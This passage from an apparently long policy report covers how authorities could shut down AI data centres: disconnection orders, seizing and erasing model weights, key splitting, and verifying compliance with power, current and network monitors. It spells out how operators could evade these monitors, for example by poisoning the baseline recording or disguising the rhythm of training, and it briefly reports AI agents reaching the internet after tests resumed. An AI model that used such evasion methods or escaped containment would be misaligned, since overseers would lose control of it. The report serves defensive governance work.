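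The standard conflicts with how the industry is growing, because companies want to train models across several campuses. This requires links like KT's, and Thiergart and colleagues concede that their rules might make such training infeasible. A developer that followed the standard would lose some speed and flexibility every day in return for protection it might never need, so many will probably not follow it unless a law or a customer requires it.

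Egress limits protect the weights but do little else. An agent attacking a hospital's computers would send too little data to exceed any of the limits above, so stopping the attack would still require somebody to disconnect the site or shut down the agent.

### Orders to carriers

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 gives the President the broadest American power over communications networks. After proclaiming that there is a state or threat of war involving the United States, the President can close "any facility or station for wire communication". The power lasts until six months after the threat ends, unless Congress sets an earlier date. According to Brookings' *Could Donald Trump claim a national security threat*, this wording covers internet networks. The President can act without a vote in Congress, according to JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025).

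Section 706 would be an awkward tool against a rogue AI. A foreign government's AI attack might amount to a threat of war, but it is not clear that a runaway agent at an American company would. A carrier's equipment is clearly a facility for wire communication, but a data centre's owner could argue that the data centre is not. According to the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, for most of the late twentieth century the section was part of plans for surviving a nuclear war. No president appears to have used it against a data centre. A bill described in the Office of Rep. Eshoo's *Preventing Unwarranted Communications Shutdowns Act* would have required the government to compensate carriers and their customers for any shutdown under section 706.

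Section 132 of Britain's Communications Act 2003 would fit better. It lets a minister, acting through the regulator Ofcom, suspend or restrict a network provider's service to protect public safety or national security. It does not require a war, but it applies to the network provider, not the data centre.

The best precedent for disconnecting particular machines came from an American court. In June 2009 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, sued Pricewert, a hosting company that traded as 3FN, alleging that criminals had used its servers to control more than 4,500 malicious programs. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Ex Parte Temporary Restraining Order and Order to Show Cause* (2009) required the data centres that housed 3FN's machines to disconnect them from the internet "and all other networks" at once, without warning the company.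 The data centres also had to secure the area and cancel 3FN's access passes, and 3FN's internet providers had to suspend its addresses. Both the data centres and the providers had to preserve their records and admit officials to check that they had complied.

The 3FN order covered nearly everything that an AI disconnection order would need. It preserved the evidence, provided for verification and was directed at the firms that controlled the links. It applied to those firms because the judge treated any provider that knowingly continued to serve 3FN as part of the case. A hearing followed within two weeks, and the court made the ban permanent in 2010 (FTC 2010).

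The FTC's shutdown of the provider also took more than 15,000 websites offline, according to FindLaw, which called the case the FTC's first attempt to stop a large provider of this kind. Robertson (2009), in *FTC shuts allegedly rogue Internet provider*, expected the victory to be short-lived because such criminals quickly find new hosts. The FTC had gathered its evidence beforehand, with help from NASA investigators and several security groups. In an AI emergency, government lawyers might have only a few hours, and the company might have broken no law. They could save time by drafting the order in advance and keeping a current list of each large data centre's carriers.

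Governments cut off whole populations far more often than single buildings. Schneier on Security's *Deliberate Internet Shutdowns* (2025) reports 296 deliberate shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024, and at least 244 in 2025 by December. Some blocked only mobile data or particular platforms, while others cut off an entire country. Carriers in those countries evidently know how to obey a broad order quickly. An order against one data centre would harm far fewer people, but most carriers have never practised carrying one out.

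## Can model weights be seized when they can be copied?

An authority can seize every copy of a model's weights that it finds, but it cannot prove it has found them all. How much this matters depends on why the authority wants the weights. "Seizing" them can mean preserving them as evidence, denying people their use, taking them into custody or destroying them, and these aims can conflict. If officials delete a model to stop it spreading, for example, investigators can no longer test it to learn what went wrong.

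### Which powers serve which aim

Preserving evidence is the easiest aim, because investigators need only one accurate copy. An authority that wants to stop people using a model, or to destroy it, has to deal with every copy. Custody requires a safe place to keep the weights and trustworthy people to guard them.

Laws and proposals written for AI mostly require that weights be preserved or not used. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would make a company keep the weights of a model it had to stop, and the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues would let inspectors test checkpoints. Older laws go further. The Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty on cybercrime, provides for copying data, making it inaccessible and seizing the machine that holds it. American trade secret law lets a court take stolen files into custody. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has ordered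 companies to delete AI models built on improperly obtained data.

| Law or proposal | Preserve as evidence | Deny use | Take custody | Destroy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (US bill) | Yes | Yes, by stopping the model | No | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | No | Yes, in the EU market | No | No |
| November 2025 treaty draft | Partly, through checkpoints | Partly, by switching off chips | No | No |
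| UK Civil Contingencies Act | Probably | Probably | If weights count as property | If weights count as property |
| Budapest Convention, Article 19 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| US trade secret law | Yes | Yes, for an alleged thief | Yes, by a court | Possibly, after a trial |
| FTC deletion orders | No | Yes | No | Yes |

### Listing the copies

Whatever the aim of a seizure, somebody first has to find out where the weights are. The developer should draft the list of locations, because no outsider knows its systems well enough. Inspectors can then check it against other records.

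| Where copies may be | Why people miss them | Records to check |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that serve the model | A copy can stay on a server's disk after its memory clears | Deployment logs |
| Backups | Software makes them automatically, sometimes in another country | Backup schedules and storage bills |
| Training checkpoints | Staff think of them as unfinished work | Storage logs |
| Partner clouds | Another company runs the machines | Contracts and transfer records |
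| Fine-tuned or compressed versions | They have different names and sizes | Records of computing jobs |
| Outside testers and early customers | The developer cannot see their systems | Contracts and download logs |

A service running Kimi K3 on 100,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips, with eight chips per copy, would hold 12,500 copies of the weights in memory. Each server may also keep a copy on its own disk so that it can restart quickly.

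Copies outside the developer's systems are especially hard to control. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared online without the company's permission. Mistral's chief executive said an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it.

A July 2025 draft of US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) guidance on erasing data assumes that an organisation knows where its information is. An organisation that doesn't know "will likely lose control of some media containing sensitive data". If a developer had copies of its weights in 200 places, and its staff had an independent 99% chance of finding each one, they would find all 200 only about 13% of the time. A developer that kept an up-to-date list of copies in normal times would do much better than one that started the list during an emergency.

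### Fingerprinting the files

Inspectors can identify each file by its cryptographic hash, a short string that a computer calculates from the file's contents. The widely used SHA-256 method produces a hash of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single digit gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. At two gigabytes a second, a computer could hash Kimi K3's weights in 13 minutes.

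A hash of the weights file doesn't reveal the weights, so a developer can give it to foreign inspectors without giving them the model. The inspectors can later use the hash to check that a sealed drive still holds the same file, or to search other storage for exact duplicates.

A file's hash won't help inspectors find an altered copy. Rounding a single parameter would change the hash but have almost no effect on how the model worked. The Mistral model leaked in a compressed form, so its hash would not have matched the original's. To find such copies, inspectors would have to compare the weights themselves. Fine-tuning usually changes most weights only slightly, so a derived model tends to resemble its parent closely.

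A matching hash also doesn't show that the developer supplied the right model. Before sealing a file, inspectors should load it, rerun some of the requests in the model's logs and compare the answers with the logged ones.

### Splitting the key among five holders

Encryption scrambles the weights so that nobody can read them without a key, which is a very large secret number. If one person held the key, they could unlock the model alone, or make it permanently unusable by losing the key. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to avoid this problem by dividing the key into shares and letting the designer choose how many are needed to recover it.

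Suppose an international agreement covers an American developer's model and requires three of five shares. The holders are the developer, the American national authority, the Chinese national authority, the head of the inspectorate and the registrar of the review panel.

A small example shows how the method works. Let the key be 7, and do all arithmetic on a clock with 17 hours, so that 17 becomes 0 and 19 becomes 2. A computer picks a random curve that starts at the key, such as:

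f(x) = 7 + 4x + x²

Each holder receives one point on the curve. The five shares are f(1) = 12, f(2) = 2, f(3) = 11, f(4) = 5 and f(5) = 1. Three points are enough to work out a curve of this kind, and therefore its value at zero, which is the key. For the first three holders, the calculation is:

key = 3 × f(1) − 3 × f(2) + f(3) = 36 − 6 + 11 = 41, which is 7 on the 17-hour clock

Two holders who combine their shares learn nothing about the key. If they know only that f(1) is 12 and f(2) is 2, the missing share could be any number from 0 to 16, and each value gives a different key. A real system uses the same arithmetic with keys so large that no computer could try them all.

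| What happens | Can the holders still unlock the model? | Can an outsider unlock it? | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer refuses to use its share | Yes, with any three of the other four | No | Go ahead without the developer |
| Hackers copy the Chinese authority's share | Yes | No, they need two more | Issue new shares to everyone and destroy the old ones |
| A fire destroys the registrar's share | Yes, with any three of the other four | No | Three holders create a replacement |

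The scheme fails if three of the five holders lose their shares, because nobody can then unlock the model, or if three shares leak to the same thief. If each share has a 5% chance of being lost, and the losses are independent, the chance of losing at least three is about 0.12%. The chance of at least three leaks is the same under the same assumptions. A capable adversary who attacks all five holders would make failure more likely.

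Requiring every share would be even riskier. In November 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research, whose members include many of the world's experts on this subject, could not read the results of its election because it needed the keys of all three trustees and one had lost his. The association held the vote again and required only two of the three keys.

The choice of holders is also a political problem. The developer and the American authority could not unlock the model by themselves, even together, which should reassure China. But the Chinese authority, the inspectorate and the registrar could unlock an American model without American consent. The United States might therefore demand a second lock with a key that only it holds. That key would also let it block any use of the model as evidence.

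Key splitting protects the weights only while they are encrypted. When three holders unlock the file, some machine has to decrypt it, and whoever controls that machine could copy the weights. The same danger exists when a computer first creates the key. The holders should jointly create the key and decrypt the file on a machine with no network connection, and erase the machine after each use.

### Erasing weights

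Deleting a file often removes only the record of where it is stored. NIST describes three stronger methods. "Clearing" overwrites the storage that a user can reach, "purging" makes recovery infeasible even in an advanced laboratory, and "destroying" also leaves the drive unusable.

Overwriting is unreliable on flash drives because data can remain in spare space that the user cannot reach. In NIST's example, a drive with 900 gigabytes of usable space has 1,024 in total. People used to overwrite hard drives as many as 39 times, but NIST now advises against this because the repeated passes add very little protection.

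Physically destroying drives is also harder than it looks. A bullet hole through a drive may leave parts of it readable, and NIST recommends shredding only for the least sensitive data. Burning or melting is more thorough, but if each of the 12,500 servers in the earlier example had eight drives, staff would have to burn or melt 100,000 drives.

Destroying the encryption key is much quicker. If a drive has encrypted its contents from the start, erasing the key makes them all unreadable, typically in a fraction of a second. This may be the only practical way to purge data from cloud storage, where customers cannot reach the physical drives. If a shared drive encrypts each customer's data with a different key, staff can erase the key to the model weights without affecting other customers' data.

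*Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025) is the final version of guidance that replaced rules from 2014. The draft sets two conditions for using encryption to sanitize a drive that are important for AI models. One is that the drive must not have held readable data before it was encrypted, because traces may remain. An authority that encrypts a developer's existing files in an emergency therefore has to purge the old drives another way.

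Every copy of the key must also be destroyed, including backups and any copy held in escrow by a third party for safekeeping. The five-way split is itself a kind of escrow, so destroying a locked model would require at least three holders to destroy their shares, and each could secretly have kept a copy.

Even perfect erasure removes only the copies somebody has found, and a thief can keep another on a drive in a drawer. Inspectors can study records of outgoing traffic, question staff and reward people who report hidden copies. These steps make a surviving copy less likely, but no test can rule one out.

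### Closed and openly released models

Sequestration can still achieve a lot for a closed model, whose developer keeps the weights secret. A cooperative developer could lock every copy it knows about. A developer that hid a copy could not openly sell access to it, and would need a lot of hardware to serve many customers. Sequestration is therefore good at ending commercial use, but much weaker against a criminal, a spy agency or an escaped AI agent, any of which may need only one copy on one server.

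The developer would also keep its training data, code and experienced staff, so it could train a similar model. For the most capable models, this would take months at a large data-centre campus, which is far easier to find than a hidden drive holding a copy of the weights. An order to sequester a model should therefore also forbid the developer from rebuilding it.

A closed model can quickly become an open one. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers. About a week later somebody posted a link to them on the message board 4chan. Meta asked some websites to take down material connected with the leak, but it could not retrieve the leaked copies.

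A government can't sequester an openly released model, because nobody knows who has copies. It could tell hosting sites to remove the files and cloud companies not to run them, which would make the model less convenient to use. Scher and colleagues think governments could also prevent large modifications, because these take much more computing power.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* suggests designing future models to run only on particular hardware, so that leaked or stolen weights would be hard to use elsewhere. It rates the readiness of this idea as low, meaning that the technology lacks even a working prototype. It rates the readiness of ordinary security for weights as medium, meaning that real-world use still needs significant effort.

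### Who should keep the locked weights?

Some models will be too useful as evidence, or too valuable, to destroy. A store of the world's most capable models would be an obvious target for thieves. A hundred models the size of Kimi K3 would fit on eight 20-terabyte hard drives, which one person could carry in a rucksack.

Whoever holds the seized weights might also be tempted to misuse them. A government could want a model's hacking abilities for its own spies. An inspector could sell a copy for far more than their salary, and nobody except the buyer might ever find out.

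| | Sealed on site | With the developer, under joint lock | In an international vault |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it works | Staff lock the drives in a cabinet in the data centre, and inspectors seal it | The developer stores the encrypted file, and five parties hold the key | Couriers take the drives to a guarded building, perhaps in another country |
| Time to set up | Hours | Hours, plus time to purge old drives | Days or weeks |
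| Main weakness | A seal shows a break-in but does not prevent one | Three holders could work together | One building attracts thieves and pressure from its host state |
| Return to the developer | Minutes | As soon as three holders can meet | Days |

Sealing the drives on site is best for the first few days. Nothing leaves the building, so the developer has less reason to fear that foreign inspectors will steal its work, and a judge can reverse a mistaken order at once. Sealing works poorly in the long term because the operator's staff or the host government could break the seal and copy the drives before anyone arrived to stop them.

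The joint lock is the better choice for a longer period. Encrypted weights are useless without the key, so the developer can store copies in several buildings without risking the loss of the model in one fire. No single government or official can unlock them. But the arrangement relies on the same incomplete list of copies as the others, and a developer that has kept a readable copy can still run the model.

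A vault would add another barrier, since someone who obtained three shares of the key would still have to steal the drives. It would be most useful when the host government itself is likely to take the model. The vault should hold only encrypted files, with the key shares kept elsewhere, and it should have no AI chips, so that its staff could not run the model there. The country where it stood would also have to protect it by law, as Luxembourg does for Estonia's data.

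The November 2025 treaty draft could create a store of this kind largely as a side effect, because its technical body could request checkpoints and finished models. The draft's training article says only this about security: the body "will maintain robust security practices". The models would be small by today's standards, but a collection from every member state would still be worth stealing.

### Are weights property or data?

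The drives that hold a model are clearly property, and officials with the right powers can seize them. But the legal status of the weights themselves varies from one law to another.

English law has long been reluctant to treat information as something a person can steal. In *Oxford v Moss* (1979), a Liverpool University student obtained an examination paper in advance, intending to read it and return it. The court held that the information on the paper was not property under the law of theft. A 2025 British law allows courts to recognise new kinds of digital property, but it was mainly meant for things like crypto-tokens, which only one person can control at a time. Model weights fit that idea badly because many people can use the same file at once. If British ministers relied on their emergency power to confiscate "property", a developer could argue that the power covered the disks but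 not the weights stored on them.

American courts have struggled with the same question. Sergey Aleynikov, a programmer at Goldman Sachs, uploaded some of the bank's trading code to a server in Germany before he left in 2009. A federal appeals court overturned his conviction in 2012, partly because the code was not a physical "good" and the bank still had it. Congress quickly widened the law on trade secrets. Weights would lose that law's protection if the developer published them. Whether copyright covers weights is less clear, because a training process sets them without a human author.

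The American position on search warrants is simpler, because the federal rules define "property" to include information. But copying data may not count as seizing it. In 2000 the FBI lured two Russian hackers to Seattle with a false job offer, recorded their passwords and used them to download files from computers in Russia. A federal judge held in 2001 that copying the files was not a seizure, because their owners could still use them. By the same reasoning, copying weights as evidence interferes with the owner much less than encrypting the original, and officials would need clearer authority to encrypt it.

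The American law closest to sequestration is the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. In extraordinary circumstances, a judge can order officers to seize a stolen trade secret without warning. The court must protect the seized material from physical and electronic access and hold a hearing within seven days. Until then, nobody may connect a seized drive to a network unless both sides agree. The court can also appoint an expert to separate the stolen files from unrelated data, and either side can ask for the material to be encrypted. These rules would suit a case where someone had stolen a developer's weights. They don't let the government seize the weights from the developer, but a new law could borrow most of the procedure.

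### Search and seizure under the Budapest Convention

The Council of Europe's Budapest Convention has a wider reach, since its members include the United States and most European countries, though not China. Article 19 requires each member to let its authorities search computers on its territory. If the data they want is on another computer in the same country and is lawfully accessible from the first, they must be able to extend the search quickly. The authorities can also order people who know how a system works to provide reasonable help.

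Once investigators find the data, Article 19 covers four measures: seizing the computer or storage device, copying the data, preserving its integrity, and making it inaccessible or removing it from the system. The convention's official explanation says that making data inaccessible can include encrypting it, and gives computer viruses as an example of data dangerous enough to justify this. It adds that removed data continues to exist and that the authorities can return it after the case, which is almost exactly what sequestering a model would involve.

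The measures are for criminal investigations, however, and a developer whose model has escaped by accident may have committed no crime. National police would apply them, and an international inspectorate could not. They also mostly apply only within a country's own territory. In a December 2024 assessment of Article 19, the Council of Europe discusses searches for data in an "unknown location". Such data could easily include a developer's cloud backups.

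If investigators do know which country holds a backup, the convention lets them ask that country's authorities to preserve the data for at least 60 days while the investigators prepare a formal request. Every member must have a contact point available day and night. An AI treaty could use the same network to ask several countries to freeze copies of a model within hours.

### Orders to delete AI models

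The FTC has gone furthest towards destroying models. In 2019 it issued an order against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that was already bankrupt. The order required the company to delete data it had improperly collected from Facebook users and any algorithms that originated "in whole or in part" from that data (Mintz, 2024).

Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, had used customers' photos to develop facial recognition. In 2021 the FTC ordered it to delete, within 90 days, any models or algorithms developed even partly from the improperly obtained data, and to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement. In 2023 the FTC also required the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete models derived from customers' images and to ask other companies that had received the images to do the same.

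These orders show that an American agency can make a company destroy a model as well as the data used to train it, but most were settlements, so the companies had agreed to the terms. The Washington Legal Foundation (2021), which campaigns for free enterprise, asked whether such an order destroys the intellectual property itself or only one use of it, and whether it extends to models derived from the deleted one. For a large AI model, the answers could determine whether the developer may rebuild it and whether hundreds of fine-tuned versions must also be deleted.

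Deletion orders would also work badly in an emergency. Ninety days is far too long, the FTC can order deletion only if a company has treated consumers unfairly or deceptively, and destroying the model would destroy evidence. The agency also now seems less keen on deletion orders. Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, quote Commissioner Mark Meador as saying that people see deletion as one of "the more extreme measures". On the day he spoke, the FTC announced a settlement with the dating site OkCupid that required no deletion.

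OkCupid gave nearly three million users' photos to the AI company Clarifai in 2014. In April 2026, Clarifai certified to the FTC that it had deleted the photos and told a congresswoman's office that it had also deleted any models trained on them, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026). It did not say how long the models had been in use. After 12 years, nobody outside the company could tell whether a licensed or derived version was still running elsewhere.

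## How would inspectors know the order was obeyed, and when could the site restart?

Inspectors can confirm that a data centre is off far more reliably than they can confirm that a company has deleted a model. Working chips use electricity and give off heat, and both are hard to hide on a large scale. It is much harder to confirm that a site has stopped one kind of AI work while continuing another.

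### Checking that everything is off

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart rate a complete power-off as one of the easiest things to verify. Inspectors could do it with existing equipment, by measuring the site's power draw, finding out what generators it has and perhaps using thermal cameras.

Inspectors would need meters on the cables that feed the racks, because a meter on the grid connection wouldn't register power from diesel generators or batteries. They could also measure the heat removed by the cooling water, which doesn't depend on where the electricity comes from. That heat, in kilowatts, is about 4.2 times the flow in litres per second times the rise in temperature in degrees Celsius. If 10 litres a second enter a hall at 20 degrees and leave at 24, the water is removing 168 kilowatts. That is roughly what 128 of Nvidia's H100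 chips and their servers use at full load, so an operator who had declared the hall empty would have to explain the reading.

Seals and cameras then help to show that the hall stays off. A seal only reveals a break-in afterwards, and North Korea broke the seals at its reactor when it wanted to restart it. Inspectors also have to count the chips, in case someone has moved them to another building, but they don't need to check every one. If an operator had swapped 1% of the chips at a large site, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one swapped chip.

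*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that frequent full inspections of the world's millions of AI chips would be infeasible. It suggests inspecting each site thoroughly once, then making random visits and supervising repairs. Repairs complicate this because AI chips fail often, and each replacement may require breaking a seal.

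| Method | What it can prove | How it could mislead | Does it exist today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power meters | How much electricity the machines use and, with fast readings, something about the work they do | A cable bypasses the meter, or batteries smooth the readings | Yes, though recognising the type of work is experimental |
| Heat and cooling readings | Roughly how much hardware is running | Equipment stays warm after a shutdown, or heat leaves by another route | Yes |
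| Seals on racks and cables | Whether anyone has opened them | An expert forges a seal, or an honest repair breaks one | Yes, though seals for individual chips need more work |
| Cameras | Whether anyone has moved or altered equipment | They have blind spots, or someone plays back old footage | Yes |
| Chip counts | Whether the declared chips are present | Undeclared chips are somewhere else | Yes |
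| Network monitors | How much data crosses each link, and whether the operator's records match it | Nobody has listed one of the links, or the operator hides data in ordinary traffic | Speed limits, yes; full monitors are at the design stage |
| Secure reports from chips | Which software a chip is running | Someone extracts the chip's secret key | Partly; current chips may not withstand an attack by a government |

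### Stopping training but keeping a hospital online

Suppose an authority orders a site to stop all training but lets it keep serving a language model to a hospital group. The operator switches off everything the hospitals don't need, leaving one "pod" (a group of 128 H100 chips joined by fast cables) running, and inspectors seal the rest.

The next step is to slow the pod's links to the outside. In a large training run, each pod works on different data, and the pods must constantly share their corrections to the model's weights. Scher and Thiergart calculate the traffic for Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, a pod must send and receive about 810 gigabytes every 6.2 seconds, or 131 gigabytes a second in each direction. When serving users, a pod that reads 40,000 tokens a second, at 17 bits each, takes in 85 kilobytes a second, about 1.5 million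 times less.

A cheating operator could compress the corrections and share them less often. Scher and Thiergart assume that each method cuts the bandwidth needed by a factor of 100, so using both would bring it down to about 13 megabytes a second. They suggest a limit of one megabit (125 kilobytes) per second, which is enough for text but about 100 times too slow for the disguised training run. A physical switch on the network equipment would set the limit, and a camera would monitor the switch.

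Loading the model under the limit would take 75 days, so the operator would have to open the link fully from time to time. Scher and Thiergart suggest perhaps once every 48 hours. At 400 gigabits per second the model loads in 16 seconds, so inspectors could keep each opening very short. Medical images are a bigger problem, because a 250-megabyte CT scan would take more than half an hour to arrive under the limit.

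The speed limit also can't stop the pod from training a model by itself. At the speed Scher and Thiergart assume, 128 chips would take just over two days to perform 10<sup>22</sup> operations, the level at which the treaty drafts start to require approval. Reaching the drafts' upper limit of 10<sup>24</sup> would take more than seven months. Adding a dangerous skill to an existing model could take much less time.

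### Listening to the electricity

Inspectors could look for training inside the pod by measuring the current its chips draw. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current sensor around the supply cable of a single Nvidia H200 chip. He recorded the chip idling, reading prompts and writing answers, and used the recordings to build a monitor that raises an alarm at anything else. He then hid 188 short bursts of training among ordinary serving. The monitor caught all of them, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

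This method's reliability depends on the original recording, which inspectors have to make on the operator's own hardware. If they forget to record one permitted task, the monitor raises false alarms whenever the chip performs it, so the mistake is easy to notice. A dishonest operator could cause a much worse failure by secretly training a model during the recording. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm's sensitivity, the monitor missed every sample of the best-disguised training and raised no extra alarms that would have revealed the tampering. It still caught more than 99% of undisguised training, so an inspector who tested it with an ordinary training run would have thought it was working.

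Kimpson recommends that inspectors supervise the recording, spread it over several days and test the monitor with training that closely resembles the permitted work. Spreading it out is important because, with a recording from a single session, the monitor wrongly flagged 29% of ordinary serving on other days.

An alarm means only that the chip has done something undeclared. The hospital could also set it off by starting to use new software overnight. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which starts an investigation but doesn't by itself prove a violation.

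His experiment was also very small, using a model with 168 million parameters, about 2,400 times fewer than Llama 3.1. If each of the pod's 128 chips produced one false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would get about 15 an hour. They would need a rule such as ignoring an alarm unless several chips raised it together.

An alternative is to teach software to recognise training in general from labelled examples. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) did this with a similar sensor and distinguished training, serving and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. They then tried four ways of disguising training. After they strengthened the software with examples of other disguises, it caught at least 99% of the training for three of the four. Inspectors wouldn't need a recording from the operator, but they would have to guess how the operator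 might cheat.

Inspectors could also measure a whole site's power use from outside the halls. During a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, so the site's power use rises and falls about once a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* that a meter taking two readings a second could detect this pattern. In their simulations, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training within five minutes, with a 1% false alarm rate.

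Operators can disguise the rhythm by varying the amount of work between pauses. The best version of this trick hid the training in up to 73% of five-minute periods. Over a full day, the meter still detected 87% of such runs, and in small-scale tests the trick nearly doubled the computing power needed to train the model. A large battery between the chips and the meter might hide the rhythm more cheaply. Some legitimate work, such as processing a large batch of hospital records, could produce a similar rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues have not yet tested the method at a real data centre.

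For the hospital site, the best combination is probably a fast meter on the sealed halls, a speed limit on the working pod, and current sensors on the pod's chips. An operator would have to defeat the speed limit and the sensors at once to use the pod in a larger training run, but only the sensors to train a model inside the pod alone.

### Reports from the chips and the network

Chips already produce readings of power use, temperature and activity, and checking these would be simpler if inspectors could trust them. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used such readings to recognise training with about 98% accuracy, though this fell to 43% for the hardest disguise. But the operator controls the machines and, as Gargiulo and Kulp note, could fake the readings or replay old ones.

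Nvidia's recent chips can produce a more trustworthy report. Each contains a secret key, which it uses to sign a statement of what software it is running. Harack and colleagues consider this one of the most promising tools available, but Nvidia did not design the feature in its H100 generation to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. Signed reports are also less useful after a full shutdown, because a chip that sends no report may be off, broken or running on a network that inspectors don't know about.

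A network monitor could check the operator's account of what went in and out. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device for every link between a data centre and the outside world. The device would send inspectors hashes, the short fingerprints described earlier, rather than the traffic itself. In a dispute, the operator could produce its stored records and inspectors could check them against the hashes.

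### What the measurements could give away

Most of these checks reveal little sensitive information. Harack and colleagues think an inspector walking through a data centre would learn hardly anything sensitive from the layout and cables. But a site meter shows how busy the machines are, which might interest a competitor.

The current sensors are more worrying because their readings could reveal the data a chip is processing. According to Harack and colleagues, 1,000 power readings a second may be enough to extract that data, and Kimpson's sensor took about 200,000. In the hospital's case, the data could include patients' records. Inspectors should analyse the readings on a sealed computer inside the building and let only the alarms out.

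The first recording also requires the operator to let inspectors check its code. Scher and Thiergart suggest giving this job to a neutral party, or to inspectors who live at the site and have limited contact with their home country. Checking the network records could expose even more, because somebody has to compare the hashes with the real traffic. Harack and colleagues propose doing this in a jointly built data centre in a neutral country, where software would check the records and report only the result.

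### Chips that need a licence to run

A lock on the chips could enforce a stop order automatically. The chips would work at full speed only while they had a valid licence, a digitally signed file that expires after a set time or amount of computing. If the authority stopped issuing licences, the chips would stop when their last licence expired. Intel already sells some processors with features that need a licence.

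In the renewal process Harack and colleagues describe, the licensing office would send the chip a random number, the chip would encrypt it with its secret key, and the office would check the answer before issuing a new licence. Because the number changes each time, the operator couldn't stockpile licences. A late request could prompt an inspection, though it might only mean that a chip had failed.

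It is hard to choose how long each licence should last. A 30-day licence could leave a dangerous system running for a month. A one-hour licence would stop it quickly, but an ordinary fault at the licensing office could then shut down every site that depended on it, including the hospital's. Harack and colleagues mention that a licence might set a chip's maximum speed, so one solution would be for the hospital's pod to slow down rather than stop when its licence expires.

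No AI chip on sale in 2026 appears to have a lock of this kind that a government or international body controls. In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test a simpler version in less than two years. This version, which could be fitted to existing chips, would put the chip and a separate controller in a box that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. They expected locks inside the chips themselves to take perhaps three to five years, and replacing old chips with new ones to take longer still.

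Critics reasonably doubt that a lock would survive a determined attack. A government that controls the building could work on the chips for years, and extracting one secret key might let it forge the answers. Frequent renewals would make tampering harder to hide, and inspectors could use cameras and power meters as a backup. If they kept up their other checks, a broken lock would leave them no worse off than they are now.

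The buyer might also distrust the lock. China could never be sure that an American chip contained only the agreed lock, because nobody can check the tens of billions of transistors in an advanced chip without destroying it. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chips. Nvidia answered that its chips had no kill switches and shouldn't have any, because hackers could exploit them. Harack and colleagues would put the lock in separate, simpler hardware that both sides could inspect or build together.

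The fear of abuse is harder to answer, because any lock that can stop an unwilling country's chips in an emergency can also stop them in a war. Harack and colleagues warn that a country could use an emergency switch against a rival in a war or a trade dispute. If several countries could each veto its use, it might never be used. They note that the country with the chips could run the licensing office itself, in full view of the others. That would protect that country from sabotage, but the lock would no longer work against a government that refused to cooperate.

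### When could the site restart?

OpenAI's experience in July shows the danger of restarting too soon: its agents reached the internet the day after it resumed the tests.

The proposed laws and treaties include little about restarting a site. NC12, the UK Parliament text, would require an incident report and measures to prevent a recurrence before a site reopened, but it doesn't name anyone to judge whether the measures are good enough. The MIRI drafts leave the decision to restart to the international body and give it no test to apply.

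The developer should explain what went wrong and how it fixed the problem, because it knows the system best. But it shouldn't certify its own repair, since it loses money every day the site is closed. Independent engineers could try to reproduce the failure, and the authority that gave the order could then decide whether the site may restart. If nobody can find the cause, the authority might let the site run an older model that never showed the problem. An operator that thought the authority was stalling could appeal.

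A supervised restart could go in stages.

| Stage | What runs | What inspectors check before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Clean start | Freshly installed software, with no AI model and no outside links | Chips, seals and meters are in order, and no unknown accounts or programs remain |
| Closed test | The model on one pod, still with no outside links | The original failure does not recur |
| Limited service | The hospital's pod, over a slow link | Several days pass without an unexplained alarm |
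| Wider service | More pods, a few at a time | The same, with the grid operator warned of each increase |
| Training | A small run first | The developer can stop it on command |

Inspectors should record the electrical signatures during the closed test, when they are already watching everything the machines do. If something goes wrong at any stage, the site should return to the previous stage. The hospital may be unable to wait for the third stage, and would then need a model at another site.

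### Drills and false alarms

NC12 would require regular drills, and a useful one would start with an unexpected call at night. Staff would have to confirm that the call came from the minister, because a criminal could do enormous damage with a fake order. They would then shut down one hall and check that its generators stayed off and that the hospital's systems switched to their backup. Inspectors could also start a disguised AI training run during the drill to test whether their monitors caught it.

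No authority appears ever to have ordered a whole AI data centre to shut down in an emergency, so nobody knows how often such orders would be mistaken. For comparison, American fire departments answer roughly two false alarms for every fire. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, a stricter version of the site meter's test raised a false alarm on three of 2,000 days without forbidden training. At that rate, daily tests at 500 honest sites would produce about five false alarms a week. A single alarm should therefore lead to a phone call or a visit, and a shutdown should require a second kind of evidence.

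Drills can cause false alarms too. On 13 January 2018 an emergency worker in Hawaii mistook a drill for a real attack and sent a missile warning to phones across the state. Officials took 38 minutes to send a correction, partly because they had never prepared a message for cancelling a false alert. An authority that can shut down data centres should prepare a cancellation order with its own authentication code and practise sending it.
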